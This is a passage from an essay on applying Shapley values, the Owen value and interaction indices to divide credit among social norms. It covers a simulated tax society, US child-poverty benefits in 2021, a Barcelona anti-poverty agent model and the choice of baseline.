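The three dividends add up to the gain of 0.5. The last one measures the interaction, and it is positive because the two norms achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value would mean that they partly duplicate each other. For example, if a speed limit and speed bumps each raised a town's safety score by 0.3 alone but by only 0.4 together, their joint dividend would be −0.2.

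The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the coalition that produces it:

φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of d(S) / |S|

The equal split follows from the properties that define the Shapley value. Suppose a game's score is the dividend of a coalition S when all members of S are present, and zero otherwise. The members of S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares of the dividend, and by the null player property everyone else gets nothing. Any table of scores is a sum of such games plus the baseline, so by additivity a norm's credit is the sum of its shares.

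Lambert's tax therefore gets −0.103 plus half of 0.209, which is 0.001, and the transfers get 0.394 plus the other half, which is 0.499. The credits would be the same if the tax always added 0.001 and the transfers always added 0.499, with no interaction between them. In that case, abolishing the tax would lower the total by only 0.001.

The drawback of dividends is their number, which is 15 for four norms and over a million for twenty. Dividends of large coalitions are also sensitive to noise in the simulations. The dividend of all four norms in the tax society adds and subtracts sixteen average scores at full weight. If the errors in those averages are independent and equally large, the dividend's standard error is four times that of a single average, compared with 0.58 times for a Shapley value. With 500 runs per coalition, the dividend's standard error could be as high as 0.18.

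### Interaction indices

An interaction index is a compromise between one number per norm and one number per coalition. The best-known is the Shapley interaction index. For two norms i and j out of n, it is

I(i, j) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i and j, of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!) × [A(S ∪ {i, j}) − A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S ∪ {j}) + A(S)]

The expression in square brackets is the amount by which norm j's presence changes what norm i adds to S. The index averages this amount over the coalitions of the remaining norms. A positive index means that the two norms tend to reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they tend to duplicate or obstruct each other. Lambert's example has only two norms, so the index equals their joint dividend of 0.209. With more norms, the index also includes a share, d(S) / (|S| − 1), of the dividend of every larger coalition S that contains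 both norms.

The index shows a designer which pairs of norms depend on each other, but it adds six numbers to the report for four norms. The indices and Shapley values also do not add up to the gain. In Lambert's example, the two Shapley values already equal the whole gain, so including the index gives a total that is 0.209 too high.

Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar developed a newer index, Faith-Shap, to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Applied to norms, its pairwise version assigns a number to each norm and each pair of norms. The sum of the numbers for the norms and pairs in a coalition estimates the coalition's gain over the baseline. Faith-Shap chooses the numbers to make this estimate exact for the full set and to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors for the other coalitions. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions.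 If Faith-Shap assigns numbers only to single norms, those numbers are the ordinary Shapley values.

For Lambert's two norms, the pairwise version fits all four scores exactly and returns the dividends −0.103, 0.394 and 0.209. Its values, unlike those of the Shapley interaction index, always add up to the gain and can be used by a designer to estimate the score of any coalition. The estimates can be poor if three or more norms together produce an effect that no pair produces.

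### Reconstructing the tax society

Montes and Sierra report Shapley values for the tax society but not the scores of the incomplete coalitions, so their papers do not contain enough information to calculate the dividends. It is possible, though, to guess the scores and check whether they lead to similar credits. The following reconstruction is a guess of this kind and not a published result. It assumes that:

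- Without the tax norm, nothing changes, whichever other norms are in force.
- With the tax norm but without at least one of the others, the score falls below the baseline, always by the same amount.
- With all four norms, the score rises by the published gain.

For fairness, the baseline score is −0.59. If an incomplete set lets every evader escape from the poorest segment, the score falls to −1, a loss of 0.41. The full set raises the score by 1.52. Only two dividends are then nonzero: −0.41 for the tax norm alone, and 1.52 + 0.41 = 1.93 for all four norms together. Each norm gets a quarter of 1.93, or 0.48, but the tax norm's own dividend of −0.41 reduces its Shapley value to 0.07.

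The full set gains 0.88 for the combined value. If incomplete sets containing the tax norm lose 0.29, the dividends are −0.29 for the tax norm alone and 1.17 for all four norms together. The tax norm's Shapley value is its own dividend plus a quarter of the joint one, −0.29 + 0.29, which is approximately zero.

| | Fairness, reconstructed | Fairness, published | Combined, reconstructed | Combined, published |
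|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The match for the combined value is weaker evidence than it looks. The loss of 0.29 is the value needed to give the tax norm a credit of zero, which automatically gives the other three norms equal credits. It doesn't follow from any figure in the papers. But the loss is plausible. It implies a combined score of −0.51 for incomplete sets. If no evader is in the poorest segment, fairness is −1 and the combined score is minus the equality score, so equality would have to be about 0.51. That is between the 0.34 of the starting societies and the 0.71 that Montes and Sierra report for the full combined set.

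The fairness figures are a better test, because the loss of 0.41 comes from the definition of fairness, not the credits. The reconstruction correctly puts the tax norm far below the other three. But the credit it gives that norm, 0.07, is 0.12 too low, which is more than noise can explain, so some incomplete sets must score above −1.

### Checking the assumptions against the credits

The published credits make a more direct check possible. If nothing changes without taxes, subtracting detection's Shapley formula from the tax norm's gives

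φ(T) − φ(D) = 1/2 × [A(T) − A(∅)] + 1/2 × [A(T, R) − A(∅)]

where T, D and R again stand for the tax, detection and redistribution norms. The fine does not appear because it has no effect when nobody catches evaders. The right-hand side is the average effect of collecting taxes without catching anyone, with and without the redistribution norm.

| | Tax credit minus detection credit | Baseline score | Average score with taxes but no detection |
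|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | −0.27 | −0.59 | −0.86 |
| Combined | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.47 |

So taxes without detection lower both fairness and the combined score, as the reconstruction assumes. The average for the combined score, −0.47, is also close to the assumed −0.51, although the 0.05 missing from the published credits could move it by that much in either direction.

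An average fairness score of −0.86 means that about 7% of the evaders are still in the poorest segment. They may have started there and been unable to get out, because the fairness set gives that segment only 2% of the fund. The other three incomplete sets with taxes include detection but lack redistribution, the fine or both. Given the tax norm's credit of 0.19, their average fairness score must be between about −0.90 and −0.72. This is below the baseline, so the second assumption of the reconstruction is roughly right on average, but too pessimistic.

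All of this depends on the fine being a surcharge on the tax owed, so an evader who owes no tax pays no fine. Montes and Sierra (2021) describe the payment as the evaded taxes plus an additional percentage, which suggests a surcharge but does not rule out a percentage of wealth. Riad and colleagues do not specify which it is either.

The credits are evidence that the fine is a surcharge. Suppose the fine in the fairness set instead took 56% of a caught evader's wealth. With a 45% chance of detection, the authority would catch each evader four or five times in ten steps on average. By a rough calculation, detection and the fine would then put about 97% of evaders in the poorest segment without any taxes. The difference between the tax and detection credits could then equal the published −0.27 only if taxes without detection left about 45% of evaders in the poorest segment. That is hard to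 believe, since only about 20% start there and an undetected evader never pays anything. Montes and Sierra's public code should settle the question.

### What the indices would show

In the reconstruction, the four norms produce their benefit only as a complete set. For the combined value, the only nonzero dividends are −0.29 for the tax norm alone and 1.17 for all four norms together.

The pairwise indices are less clear. Every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1.17 / 3 = 0.39, because each pair gets a third of the four-norm dividend. A designer would rightly conclude from these indices that all the norms depend on one another, but could not tell whether two of them are enough. The six indices add up to 2.34, far more than the gain of 0.88.

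Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.35, the tax norm −0.52, and each other norm −0.23. Before rounding, these numbers add up to 0.88. Detection does no harm alone in the reconstruction, but its value is negative because Faith-Shap has to represent a four-norm effect with pairs, which would otherwise predict too much benefit for smaller coalitions. The negative values correct only part of this error. For detection, the fine and redistribution without taxes, Faith-Shap still predicts a gain of 0.35, when the actual gain is zero.

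### Zero credit, but the whole gain at stake

If the fine is a surcharge on tax owed, removing the tax norm from the full set returns the society to its baseline. No one owes tax, so evaders pay no fines, the fund stays empty, and nobody's wealth changes. Removing the tax norm therefore eliminates the norm set's entire gain. This conclusion depends only on the first assumption of the reconstruction, not on the guesses about incomplete sets.

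| | Tax norm's published credit | Loss from removing the tax norm |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 1.52 |
| Combined | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The tax norm is therefore not a null norm for the combined value, although Montes and Sierra's monotonicity test had not ruled that out. It adds 0.88 to the alignment of the other three norms, but its credit is zero because it lowers alignment in smaller coalitions. Even if the missing 0.05 belongs to the tax norm, its credit is only a small fraction of the 0.88 that would be lost by removing it.

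The tax norm's low credit is still somewhat informative. In the reconstruction, removing detection, the fine or redistribution would be even worse than removing the tax norm, because taxes would remain in force without a norm they need. The combined score would drop by 1.17, to below the baseline. Ranking the norms by removal loss therefore also puts the tax norm last, but removing it would still undo everything the norm set achieves.

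## Real tax and benefit systems

Economists use the same calculation to divide credit among real taxes and benefits. Hierro, Gómez-Alvarez and Atienza (2012) adopted it in *The Contribution of US Taxes and Social Transfers to Income Redistribution* because, as in Lambert's example, the separate effects of several policies do not add up to their joint effect.

### Shorrocks's framework

The economist Anthony Shorrocks circulated the general method in 1999 and published it in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013). An analyst chooses an index of inequality or poverty and lists the causes that might explain its level or its change. When the causes are removed one after another, each one's effect depends on which others have already been removed, just as with norms. Shorrocks therefore averages each cause's effect over every order of removal, which gives its Shapley value.

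The method can also divide an outcome among causes other than rules. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) list applications from the volatility of firms' output to racial differences in wealth, and they consider the method underused.

Studies of tax and benefit systems often need a microsimulation model, a program that applies a country's rules to a survey of real households and calculates what each one pays and receives. The analyst can then run one year's rules on another year's population. *Did transfer policy change New Zealand disposable income inequality* does this for 1988–91 and 2010–13. With the rules and the population as the only two causes, the credit for the change in rules is

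½ × [I(new rules, old population) − I(old rules, old population)] + ½ × [I(new rules, new population) − I(old rules, new population)]

where I is the inequality index. If the new rules would have lowered the index by 0.02 in the old population and by 0.04 in the new one, they get credit for a fall of 0.03. The New Zealand study averages the two because neither order makes more economic sense than the other. That is a good reason when it holds. Someone who wants to know what repealing the new rules would do today should use only the second bracket.

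A calculation like this treats the whole tax and benefit system as a single norm. Studies of reforms often do the same. Jara, Montesdeoca and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of tax-benefit reforms in Ecuador*, use simulated income distributions to separate the effects of the reforms from those of changes in demography and market incomes. They find that the reforms helped to reduce poverty and inequality between 2003 and 2020, but contributed almost nothing to the recovery of 2020–22. Because these findings are about the reforms as a whole, a legislator could not use them to decide which reform to keep.

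The Policy Center for the New South, a think tank, used a 2019 household survey and a Shapley decomposition to find how much each tax and subsidy in Morocco raises or lowers poverty and inequality, separately for towns and the countryside. The system as a whole reduces both, although value-added tax is regressive.

Reporting such contributions as percentages, as readers often want, can mislead. Audoly and colleagues warn that some contributions may be negative, and the remaining shares then total more than 100%. Dividing each tax's separate effect by the sum of those effects also gives percentages that add up to 100, so a total of 100% doesn't show that the shares are Shapley values.

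The shares also depend heavily on which value the analyst scores. *The redistribution effect of taxation in emerging economies* uses the MicroZamod model to study Zambia's taxes from 2010 to 2019. Taxes raised the poverty rate by two percentage points on average. Value-added tax accounted for 72.6% of that rise, turnover tax for 19.3%, income tax for only 4.2% and excise duties for 3.8%. But income tax contributed 70% of the reduction in the Gini index.

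### Three American benefits in 2021

Data from the United States allow a comparison of Shapley values with removal losses. Giorgianni, Koutavas and Wimer (2025), in *"Stacking" Matters*, studied twelve benefit programmes that together cut child poverty from 25.2% to 5.2% in 2021. They used the Census Bureau's annual income survey and a poverty measure that includes non-cash benefits. They added the programmes to families' other resources one at a time and recalculated the poverty rate after each.

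They moved three programmes through the sequence:

- Unemployment insurance, which Congress had temporarily made more generous during the pandemic.
- The third round of stimulus cheques, worth up to $1,400 per person.
- The Child Tax Credit, which was temporarily worth up to $3,600 per child.

The Child Tax Credit lowers child poverty by 7.1 percentage points if it is counted first of the twelve programmes, but by 4.0 if it is counted last. The figure for the cheques falls from 5.6 to 3.1 points, and for unemployment insurance from 1.0 to 0.7. The Census Bureau subtracts one programme from a family's resources and checks whether the family becomes poor. It therefore always counts that programme last, and its figures are removal losses.

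Giorgianni and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values. They followed one basic sequence, and their tables cover 44 of the 4,096 possible coalitions of twelve programmes, but these include every combination of the three programmes above when Social Security, Supplemental Security Income and cash welfare are in place and the other six programmes are not. Those combinations are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the three programmes within this smaller system.

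| Programmes added | Children moved out of poverty |
|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | 703,000 |
| Cheques | 4,220,000 |
| Child Tax Credit | 5,241,000 |
| Unemployment insurance and cheques | 4,909,000 |
| Unemployment insurance and Child Tax Credit | 5,900,000 |
| Cheques and Child Tax Credit | 8,745,000 |
| All three | 9,389,000 |

The Child Tax Credit is added first in a third of the orders, where it moves 5,241,000 children out of poverty, and last in another third, where it moves 4,480,000. In the remaining orders it is added second, and moves 5,197,000 after unemployment insurance or 4,525,000 after the cheques. Its Shapley value is the average over all the orders, about 4,861,000 children.

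| | Added alone | Shapley value | Share of total | Removal loss among the three | Removal loss among all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Tax Credit | 5,241,000 | 4,861,000 | 52% | 4,480,000 | 2,967,000 |
| Cheques | 4,220,000 | 3,855,000 | 41% | 3,489,000 | 2,292,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | 703,000 | 674,000 | 7% | 644,000 | 512,000 |

All the columns rank the programmes in the same order. The three removal losses total 8,613,000, which is less than the joint effect. In the tax society, removing one norm could undo the whole joint effect, but here the removal losses are smaller than the Shapley values because the programmes partly duplicate each other. Many children would have escaped poverty with either the cheques or the Child Tax Credit alone, and the joint dividend of these two programmes is −716,000.

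Small losses from removing single policies can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of larger cuts. Removing the Child Tax Credit and the cheques together would return 8,686,000 children to poverty, about 717,000 more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This mattered in 2021 because the cheques were a one-off payment and the expansion of the Child Tax Credit expired at the end of the year.

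Whether the programmes seem to duplicate or reinforce each other depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Giorgianni and colleagues also report each programme's effect as a percentage of the poverty that remains when it is added. On that scale, the Child Tax Credit's effect rises from 28.2% when it is added first to 43.8% when it is added last, because fewer children are still poor by then.

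Averaging a programme's effects across the twelve positions also gives a rough estimate of its Shapley value in the full system, because the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. This estimate attributes 5.8 of the 20 percentage points to the Child Tax Credit, 4.5 to the cheques and 0.9 to unemployment insurance. But it uses only one coalition of each size. For example, the tables cover only one of the 462 sets of five programmes that could precede the Child Tax Credit.

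### What counts as one programme

Giorgianni and colleagues count the Child Tax Credit as a single programme, although it consisted of an older credit and a temporary expansion. Splitting it can change the Shapley values, as it did with the town's cameras. In an invented example, a single parent with a child under six owes no income tax and is $5,500 below the poverty line. The cheques provide $2,800 and the Child Tax Credit $3,600, so the family needs both to escape poverty. If escaping poverty counts as a gain of 1, each programme gets 1/2.

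Now suppose an analyst splits the Child Tax Credit into its two parts. Under the old rules, the family could have received a refund of at most $1,400, so the expansion adds $2,200. No two of the three payments reach $5,500, so the family needs all three, and each gets 1/3. The total for the Child Tax Credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the family receives the same amount of money.

Splitting a norm can lower its total Shapley value. Suppose a gain of 1 requires norm A and at least one of two interchangeable clauses of norm B. Counting the clauses separately gives A 2/3 and each clause 1/6, so B's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

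### The Owen value

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. For the family, the two parts of the Child Tax Credit form one group and the cheques form another. The last payment to arrive lifts the family out of poverty and is credited with the whole gain.

| Order of arrival | Payment that earns the gain | Used in the Owen value? |
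|---|---|---|
| Cheques, old credit, expansion | Expansion | Yes |
| Cheques, expansion, old credit | Old credit | Yes |
| Old credit, expansion, cheques | Cheques | Yes |
| Expansion, old credit, cheques | Cheques | Yes |
| Old credit, cheques, expansion | Expansion | No |
| Expansion, cheques, old credit | Old credit | No |

The cheques produce the gain in two of the four remaining orders, so their share is again 1/2. The old credit and the expansion get 1/4 each. In the town with speed cameras, grouping the two camera norms would likewise restore the speed limit's share to 0.4 and give the camera norms 0.15 each.

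In general, the Owen value of norm i is

the sum, over all sets H of other groups and all coalitions S of norms from i's own group without i, of w(H) × w(S) × [A(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − A(H ∪ S)]

Inside A, H stands for all the norms in the chosen groups. With m groups in total and g norms in i's group, the weights are

w(H) = |H|! × (m − |H| − 1)! / m!

w(S) = |S|! × (g − |S| − 1)! / g!

where |H| is the number of groups in H. These are the ordinary Shapley weights, first for the groups and then for the norms within a group. As a result, a group's total is always the Shapley value that it would have as a single norm, however finely an analyst splits it.

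For a given list of norms, grouping changes the credits only if three or more norms interact. When an effect depends on exactly two norms, each gets half of it whether or not they are in the same group. The three American programmes interact almost entirely in pairs, so putting the cheques and the Child Tax Credit in one group changes each programme's credit by at most about 200 children.

An analyst who uses the Owen value has to choose the groups. Congress created both the cheques and the expansion of the Child Tax Credit in the American Rescue Plan Act, so an analyst could reasonably group those two and leave the old credit by itself. The old credit's share in the invented family's case would then be 1/2 instead of 1/4. Grouping by law suits an assessment of the Act, while a comparison of programmes calls for grouping by programme, but the analyst should choose before seeing the shares.

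### Five tax rates as one norm

Montes and Sierra count the tax society's five tax rates as one norm. They could have counted each rate separately, since the rates, unlike the redistribution shares, do not have to add up to a fixed total. The society would then have eight norms and 256 coalitions.

In the earlier reconstruction of the combined value, taxes lower the score by 0.29 unless all the other norms are present, and the full set raises it by 0.88. If all five tax rates are needed for either effect, counting them separately gives very different credits than counting them together.

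| | Tax rates as one norm | Tax rates as five norms | Five norms, Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tax rates together | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Detection | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Fine | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

This exaggerates the effect, because the combined set taxes the poorest segment at only 2%, and that rate can hardly be essential. The real scores could also move the total the other way if some rates can substitute for others. Still, the zero that surprised Montes and Sierra was assigned to the five rates as a block, so it is not evidence that each rate would get zero if listed separately.

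Treating the rates as one norm makes sense if the authority wants to compare taxation with detection. If it wants to know which rate to change, it could group the rates and calculate their Owen values. That would require scores for all 256 coalitions, though the other three norms' credits would still need only the original 16.

### Behaviour held fixed

The American figures assume that people would earn the same amount whichever benefits they received, and most studies of this kind assume something similar. In a survey of methods for assessing who gains and loses from taxes and benefits, Amjad, Lustig and Popova (2026) note that the usual models leave out changes in behaviour and wider effects on prices and wages. In *Enhancing tax-benefit modelling functionality*, van de Ven, Richiardi and colleagues (2026) call the effects that such models do capture the "morning after" effects of a reform.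 They describe an extension of UKMOD, a model of the British system, that allows for changes in how much people work.

Holding behaviour fixed can cause errors in either direction. The National Academies' *A Roadmap to Reducing Child Poverty* (2019) gives two American examples. Abolishing the Earned Income Tax Credit, which only working people can claim, could reduce earnings and so increase poverty by more than the lost payments alone would. Abolishing food stamps could increase poverty by less, because some recipients might work more. An analyst who ignores these responses may therefore give too little credit to the first programme and too much to the second.

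These responses can be large. When Britain made its benefits and tax credits more generous between 1998 and 2001, partly to encourage people to work, the incentive effect accounted for a third of the fall in the poverty rate among single-parent households.

The assumption that behaviour stays fixed is a bigger problem for Shapley values than for removal losses. Estimating a removal loss means imagining the country without one programme. A Shapley value for one of twelve programmes also compares a country with none of them to a country with only that one, and gives this comparison a weight of 1/12. Without Social Security, many Americans would presumably save more, retire later or live with relatives, so the 25.2% poverty rate at the start of the sequence is hypothetical rather than a forecast. The tax society has the same limitation in a simpler form. Its 190 honest agents keep paying even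 in coalitions where the authority never catches anyone, so the detection norm gets no credit for deterring evasion.

Many respondents to the American survey fail to report unemployment insurance. Giorgianni and colleagues point out that correcting for this would increase the programme's estimated effect, so its 7% share is probably too low.

Structural economic models let workers and firms respond to policy, but they can be difficult to run for every coalition. When some scores are missing, *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) calculates the lowest and highest Shapley values consistent with the available simulations. Its example has three causes of economic change, including firing costs and tariffs. Lower firing costs are linked to lower unemployment, but the ranges for inequality are too wide to rank the three causes.

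## Anti-poverty norms and the choice of baseline

Most studies of real taxes and benefits assume that people behave the same way whatever the rules are. An agent-based model, which simulates each person separately, can let people react to the rules. In *A norm optimisation approach to SDGs*, Curto, Montes and colleagues (2022) proposed using one to study whether discrimination against the poor, which the philosopher Adela Cortina calls aporophobia, makes anti-poverty policies less effective. Their plan included a Shapley analysis of the norms.

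### From the proposal to a model of Barcelona

The proposal concerns norms that promote social solidarity, such as redistribution, and norms that promote equal opportunity. Curto and colleagues worry that talk of equal opportunity leads people to blame the poor for their situation. They planned to search for the norm settings that reduce poverty most, then calculate each norm's Shapley value for poverty reduction to help show how the optimised norms work. They also wanted to give each agent a range of acceptable norm settings, depending on its attitude to the poor. An agent that disliked a norm would then be less willing to obey it.

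In their first detailed design, *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2022), Montes, Curto and colleagues dropped the attitudes because they found too little psychological research on prejudice against the poor to model it in individuals. They placed it in the laws instead, with charities judging how discriminatory each law is. One of their sample laws from Barcelona fines people €100 to €600 for misusing public furniture, for example by sleeping on a bench. Another offers a minimum income, but only to people with a home address, residency in Spain and a bank account. The design assumes that everyone knows the laws and that the authorities apply them perfectly.

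The agents have needs such as food, shelter and belonging, which become more urgent until they do something about them. An agent gives each available action a score,

score = the sum, over all needs, of importance × urgency × expected satisfaction

and takes the action with the highest score.

Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) built the model in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* and ran it with 100 agents, whose profiles they drew from data on four districts of Barcelona. Each run covers four months. Employed agents have to go to work and everyone has to sleep at night, but from 5 pm they choose what to do. The charities consider three of the model's six norms discriminatory.

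| Norm | Discriminatory? | Effect on the Gini index when in force alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit of 700 a month | No | Falls |
| 2. Minimum income of 735 a month for anyone without money | No | Rises by about 3.5% |
| 3. Home for anyone who is homeless | No | Rises by about 3.5% |
| 4. Fine for sleeping on the street or minor crime | Yes | Rises by about 3.5% |
| 5. Prison for those who cannot pay the fine | Yes | Rises by 18.3% |
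| 6. Eviction of anyone without money | Yes | Rises by 4.7% |

The three supportive norms together lower the Gini index by 18.8%, and the three discriminatory norms together raise it by 20.8%. With no norms, 24% of agents end up bankrupt, compared with 7% under the supportive norms and 39% under the discriminatory ones.

Aguilera and colleagues treat these results as evidence that discrimination against the poor is associated with inequality. But the simulation does not use the charities' labels. The supportive norms give poor agents money or housing, and the discriminatory ones take away their money, homes or freedom, so the model cannot separate the effect of discrimination from that of redistribution.

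### No published Shapley values

Aguilera and colleagues simulated all 64 coalitions of the six norms, ten times each. These simulations provide everything a Shapley analysis needs, but they did not report one. They also did not optimise the norms, which have fixed amounts instead of adjustable parameters. The project's website, NOA-Poverty, describes a third stage that will search for the best levels of solidarity norms, and a planned comparison of Barcelona with Johannesburg and New York.

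The project then moved to a new framework, which will evaluate laws by the opportunities they give people. Aguilera (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts*, describes the 2024 model as a proof of concept that needs refinement before it can inform real policy. The two 2025 papers that describe the new framework contain no simulation results or Shapley values. The analysis planned in 2022 had therefore not appeared in the project's main papers by August 2025.

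In the 2024 results, minimum income and housing each raise the Gini index when they are the only norm. Yet the coalition with the lowest index of all 64, at 0.405, consists of these two norms and the unemployment benefit, so removing either minimum income or housing from it would raise the index. Like Lambert's regressive tax, the two norms seem to increase inequality on their own but reduce it when combined with the right measures.

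But the evidence for the harm is weak. The index varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the standard error is about 0.006 for an average of ten runs and about 0.009 for the difference between two such averages. A rise of 3.5% is only about twice the latter. Shapley values would be more precise because they combine all 64 averages. Each credit would have a standard error of about 0.38 × 0.006, or 0.002, by the calculation used for the tax society.

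One can also estimate credits for the two groups of norms. The supportive group's credit is the average of two effects: its effect alone, a fall of about 0.09, and its effect when added to the discriminatory group. The second effect depends on the index with all six norms in force, which must lie between the lowest and highest results of the 64 coalitions, 0.405 and 0.600. The supportive group is therefore credited with lowering the index by between 0.04 and 0.15, and the discriminatory group with raising it by between about 0.05 and 0.15.

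### Three baselines

All these comparisons use a society without the six norms as the baseline. That society still changes: its agents work and spend money, and about a quarter of them end up bankrupt. Montes and Sierra want a baseline that keeps the society unchanged, as theirs does in the tax society, but no setting of the six norms would do this in the Barcelona model. They mention that unregulated agents could in principle exchange money as they please, though their own simulation has no such exchanges.

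An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. A city has a benefit for the poor but no housing guarantee. It considers raising the benefit slightly and introducing the guarantee. Its equality score is now 0.10, and simulations predict these scores after a year:

| | No housing guarantee | Housing guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Current benefit | 0.08 | 0.17 |
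| Raised benefit | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The city could choose any of three baselines:

- With no rule as the baseline, an absent norm means no benefit or no guarantee. The credits answer the question of what each law achieves compared with not having it.
- With the law in force as the baseline, an absent norm keeps its present settings. The credits answer the question of what each change contributes to the reform.
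- With a frozen society as the baseline, the empty coalition gets today's score of 0.10. The credits divide the change between today and the end of the year.

| Baseline | Gain to be divided | Benefit | Housing guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Law in force | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| Frozen society | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.025 |

The benefit gets three times as much credit as the guarantee when the baseline is no rule. When the baseline is the law in force, the guarantee gets almost four times as much credit as the benefit, because most of the benefit already exists. Both rankings are correct. The first would help a city deciding whether to abolish one of the laws, and the second would help a city that can afford only one of the changes.

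The frozen baseline gives the housing guarantee a negative credit, although the guarantee raises equality in every row of the first table. The reason is that the city would become less equal over the year without any laws, from 0.10 to −0.10. The frozen baseline leaves this decline out of the empty coalition's score but includes it in every other score, so whichever norm arrives first takes the blame. Each of n norms arrives first in 1/n of the orders, so its credit falls by

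(starting score − score without any norms after a year) / n

Here that is 0.20 / 2 = 0.10 for each norm. Even a norm that does nothing would lose its share. If the city added a third law, on the colour of its application forms, that law would get a credit of −0.07. In a society that was becoming more equal by itself, the same law would get a positive credit.

A frozen baseline therefore suits only a society that would not change without its norms. For other societies, the designer can separately report the change that would happen without norms. In the example, equality falls by 0.20 without any laws, and the two laws then raise it by 0.30.

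The other two baselines also have drawbacks. Scores for a city without any benefit are harder to estimate because nobody has observed such a city recently. The law in force is much better documented, but if it is the baseline, two cities that end up with identical laws can give them different credits because they started from different ones. The designer also has to describe the current law accurately. Aguilera and colleagues list it in a simplified form that gives the minimum income to anyone without money and doesn't require an address or a bank account, so their version is more generous to homeless people than the actual law.

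### What "no rule" means

Even "no rule" can be ambiguous. In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) give a small example in which a legal norm lets only registered residents of Barcelona use primary healthcare. A sick person gets a reward of +10 for receiving care and −10 for going without.

Suppose one registered and one unregistered person are ill, and the designer adds up their rewards. With the norm, the total is 0. If nobody may exclude patients without the norm, both people receive care and the total is +20, so the norm's credit is −20. If nobody has a right to care without the norm, both go without and the total is −20, so its credit is +20. The designer therefore has to know whether the norm grants or restricts access to care, which depends on what the rest of the legal system would provide without it.

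### Several ways to freeze the tax society

The frozen-society condition does not determine a single baseline, even where a designer can meet it. Montes and Sierra set the baseline fine to zero in the tax society, but any other fine would leave the society just as frozen, because nobody ever pays a fine when there are no taxes and nobody is caught.

Suppose the designer sets the baseline fine to 56%, the rate in the norm set optimised for fairness. Removing the fine norm then leaves the fine unchanged in every coalition, so the norm is null and its credit for fairness is 0 instead of 0.42. The full set and the starting state are the same, so the total gain is still 1.52, but it is now divided among the other three norms. In the earlier reconstruction of the tax society, the tax norm's credit would rise from 0.07 to 0.23, and those of redistribution and detection from 0.48 to 0.64.

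The designer has the same freedom with other norms. The baseline redistribution shares could be those of the fairness set, because the fund is empty. The published credits suggest that the fine is a surcharge on the tax owed. If so, a caught evader who owes no tax pays nothing, and the baseline chance of detection could be 45%. The designer could make all three changes at once. Only the tax rates have to be zero, since any tax would move money.

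| Frozen baseline | Tax | Redistribution | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra's | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Redistribution, detection and fine as in the fairness set | 1.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the combined value, the tax norm's credit would rise from 0.00 to 0.88. Montes and Sierra raise the question of uniqueness only for a baseline whose alignment is zero, but it also applies to frozen baselines.

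Most people would reject a baseline fine of 56% because it isn't what "no fine" means. This sensible objection relies on the meaning of the norm, not on whether the society changes under the baseline. It would also rule out a baseline with a 45% chance of detection. But it doesn't determine the redistribution shares, because the authority has to do something with the money it collects, and no way of splitting the money amounts to having no rule. The designer could define the absence of redistribution as equal shares, as Montes and Sierra do, or as leaving the money in the fund. The second definition would need a new parameter and would change the credit given to redistribution.

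### The same dispute in machine learning

Researchers who explain machine-learning predictions have argued over a similar problem. They treat a model's inputs, called features, as players and divide its prediction among them. For a loan decision, the features might include the applicant's income and age. To score a coalition of features, they have to choose what values to give the model in place of the absent features.

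Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways to handle absent features. Baseline Shapley replaces each absent feature with its value in a chosen baseline input, exactly as Montes and Sierra replace the parameters of an absent norm. The conditional method averages the model's predictions over all cases in the data that share the values of the features present.

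The conditional method can credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model's output is y² and doesn't depend on a second feature, x. The case to be explained has x = 5 and y = 5, and no other case in the data has either value. Learning that x is 5 therefore reveals that y is 5, so the two features get equal credit.

A designer who compared existing countries instead of simulating norms would have the same difficulty. If every country with a minimum income also had free school meals, the meals would get credit for the effects of the minimum income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature should mean intervening on it, which breaks its link with the others, and that the conditional method is therefore wrong. Their argument is even more convincing for norms, because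 a parliament that repeals a law intervenes in this sense and leaves its other laws in force.

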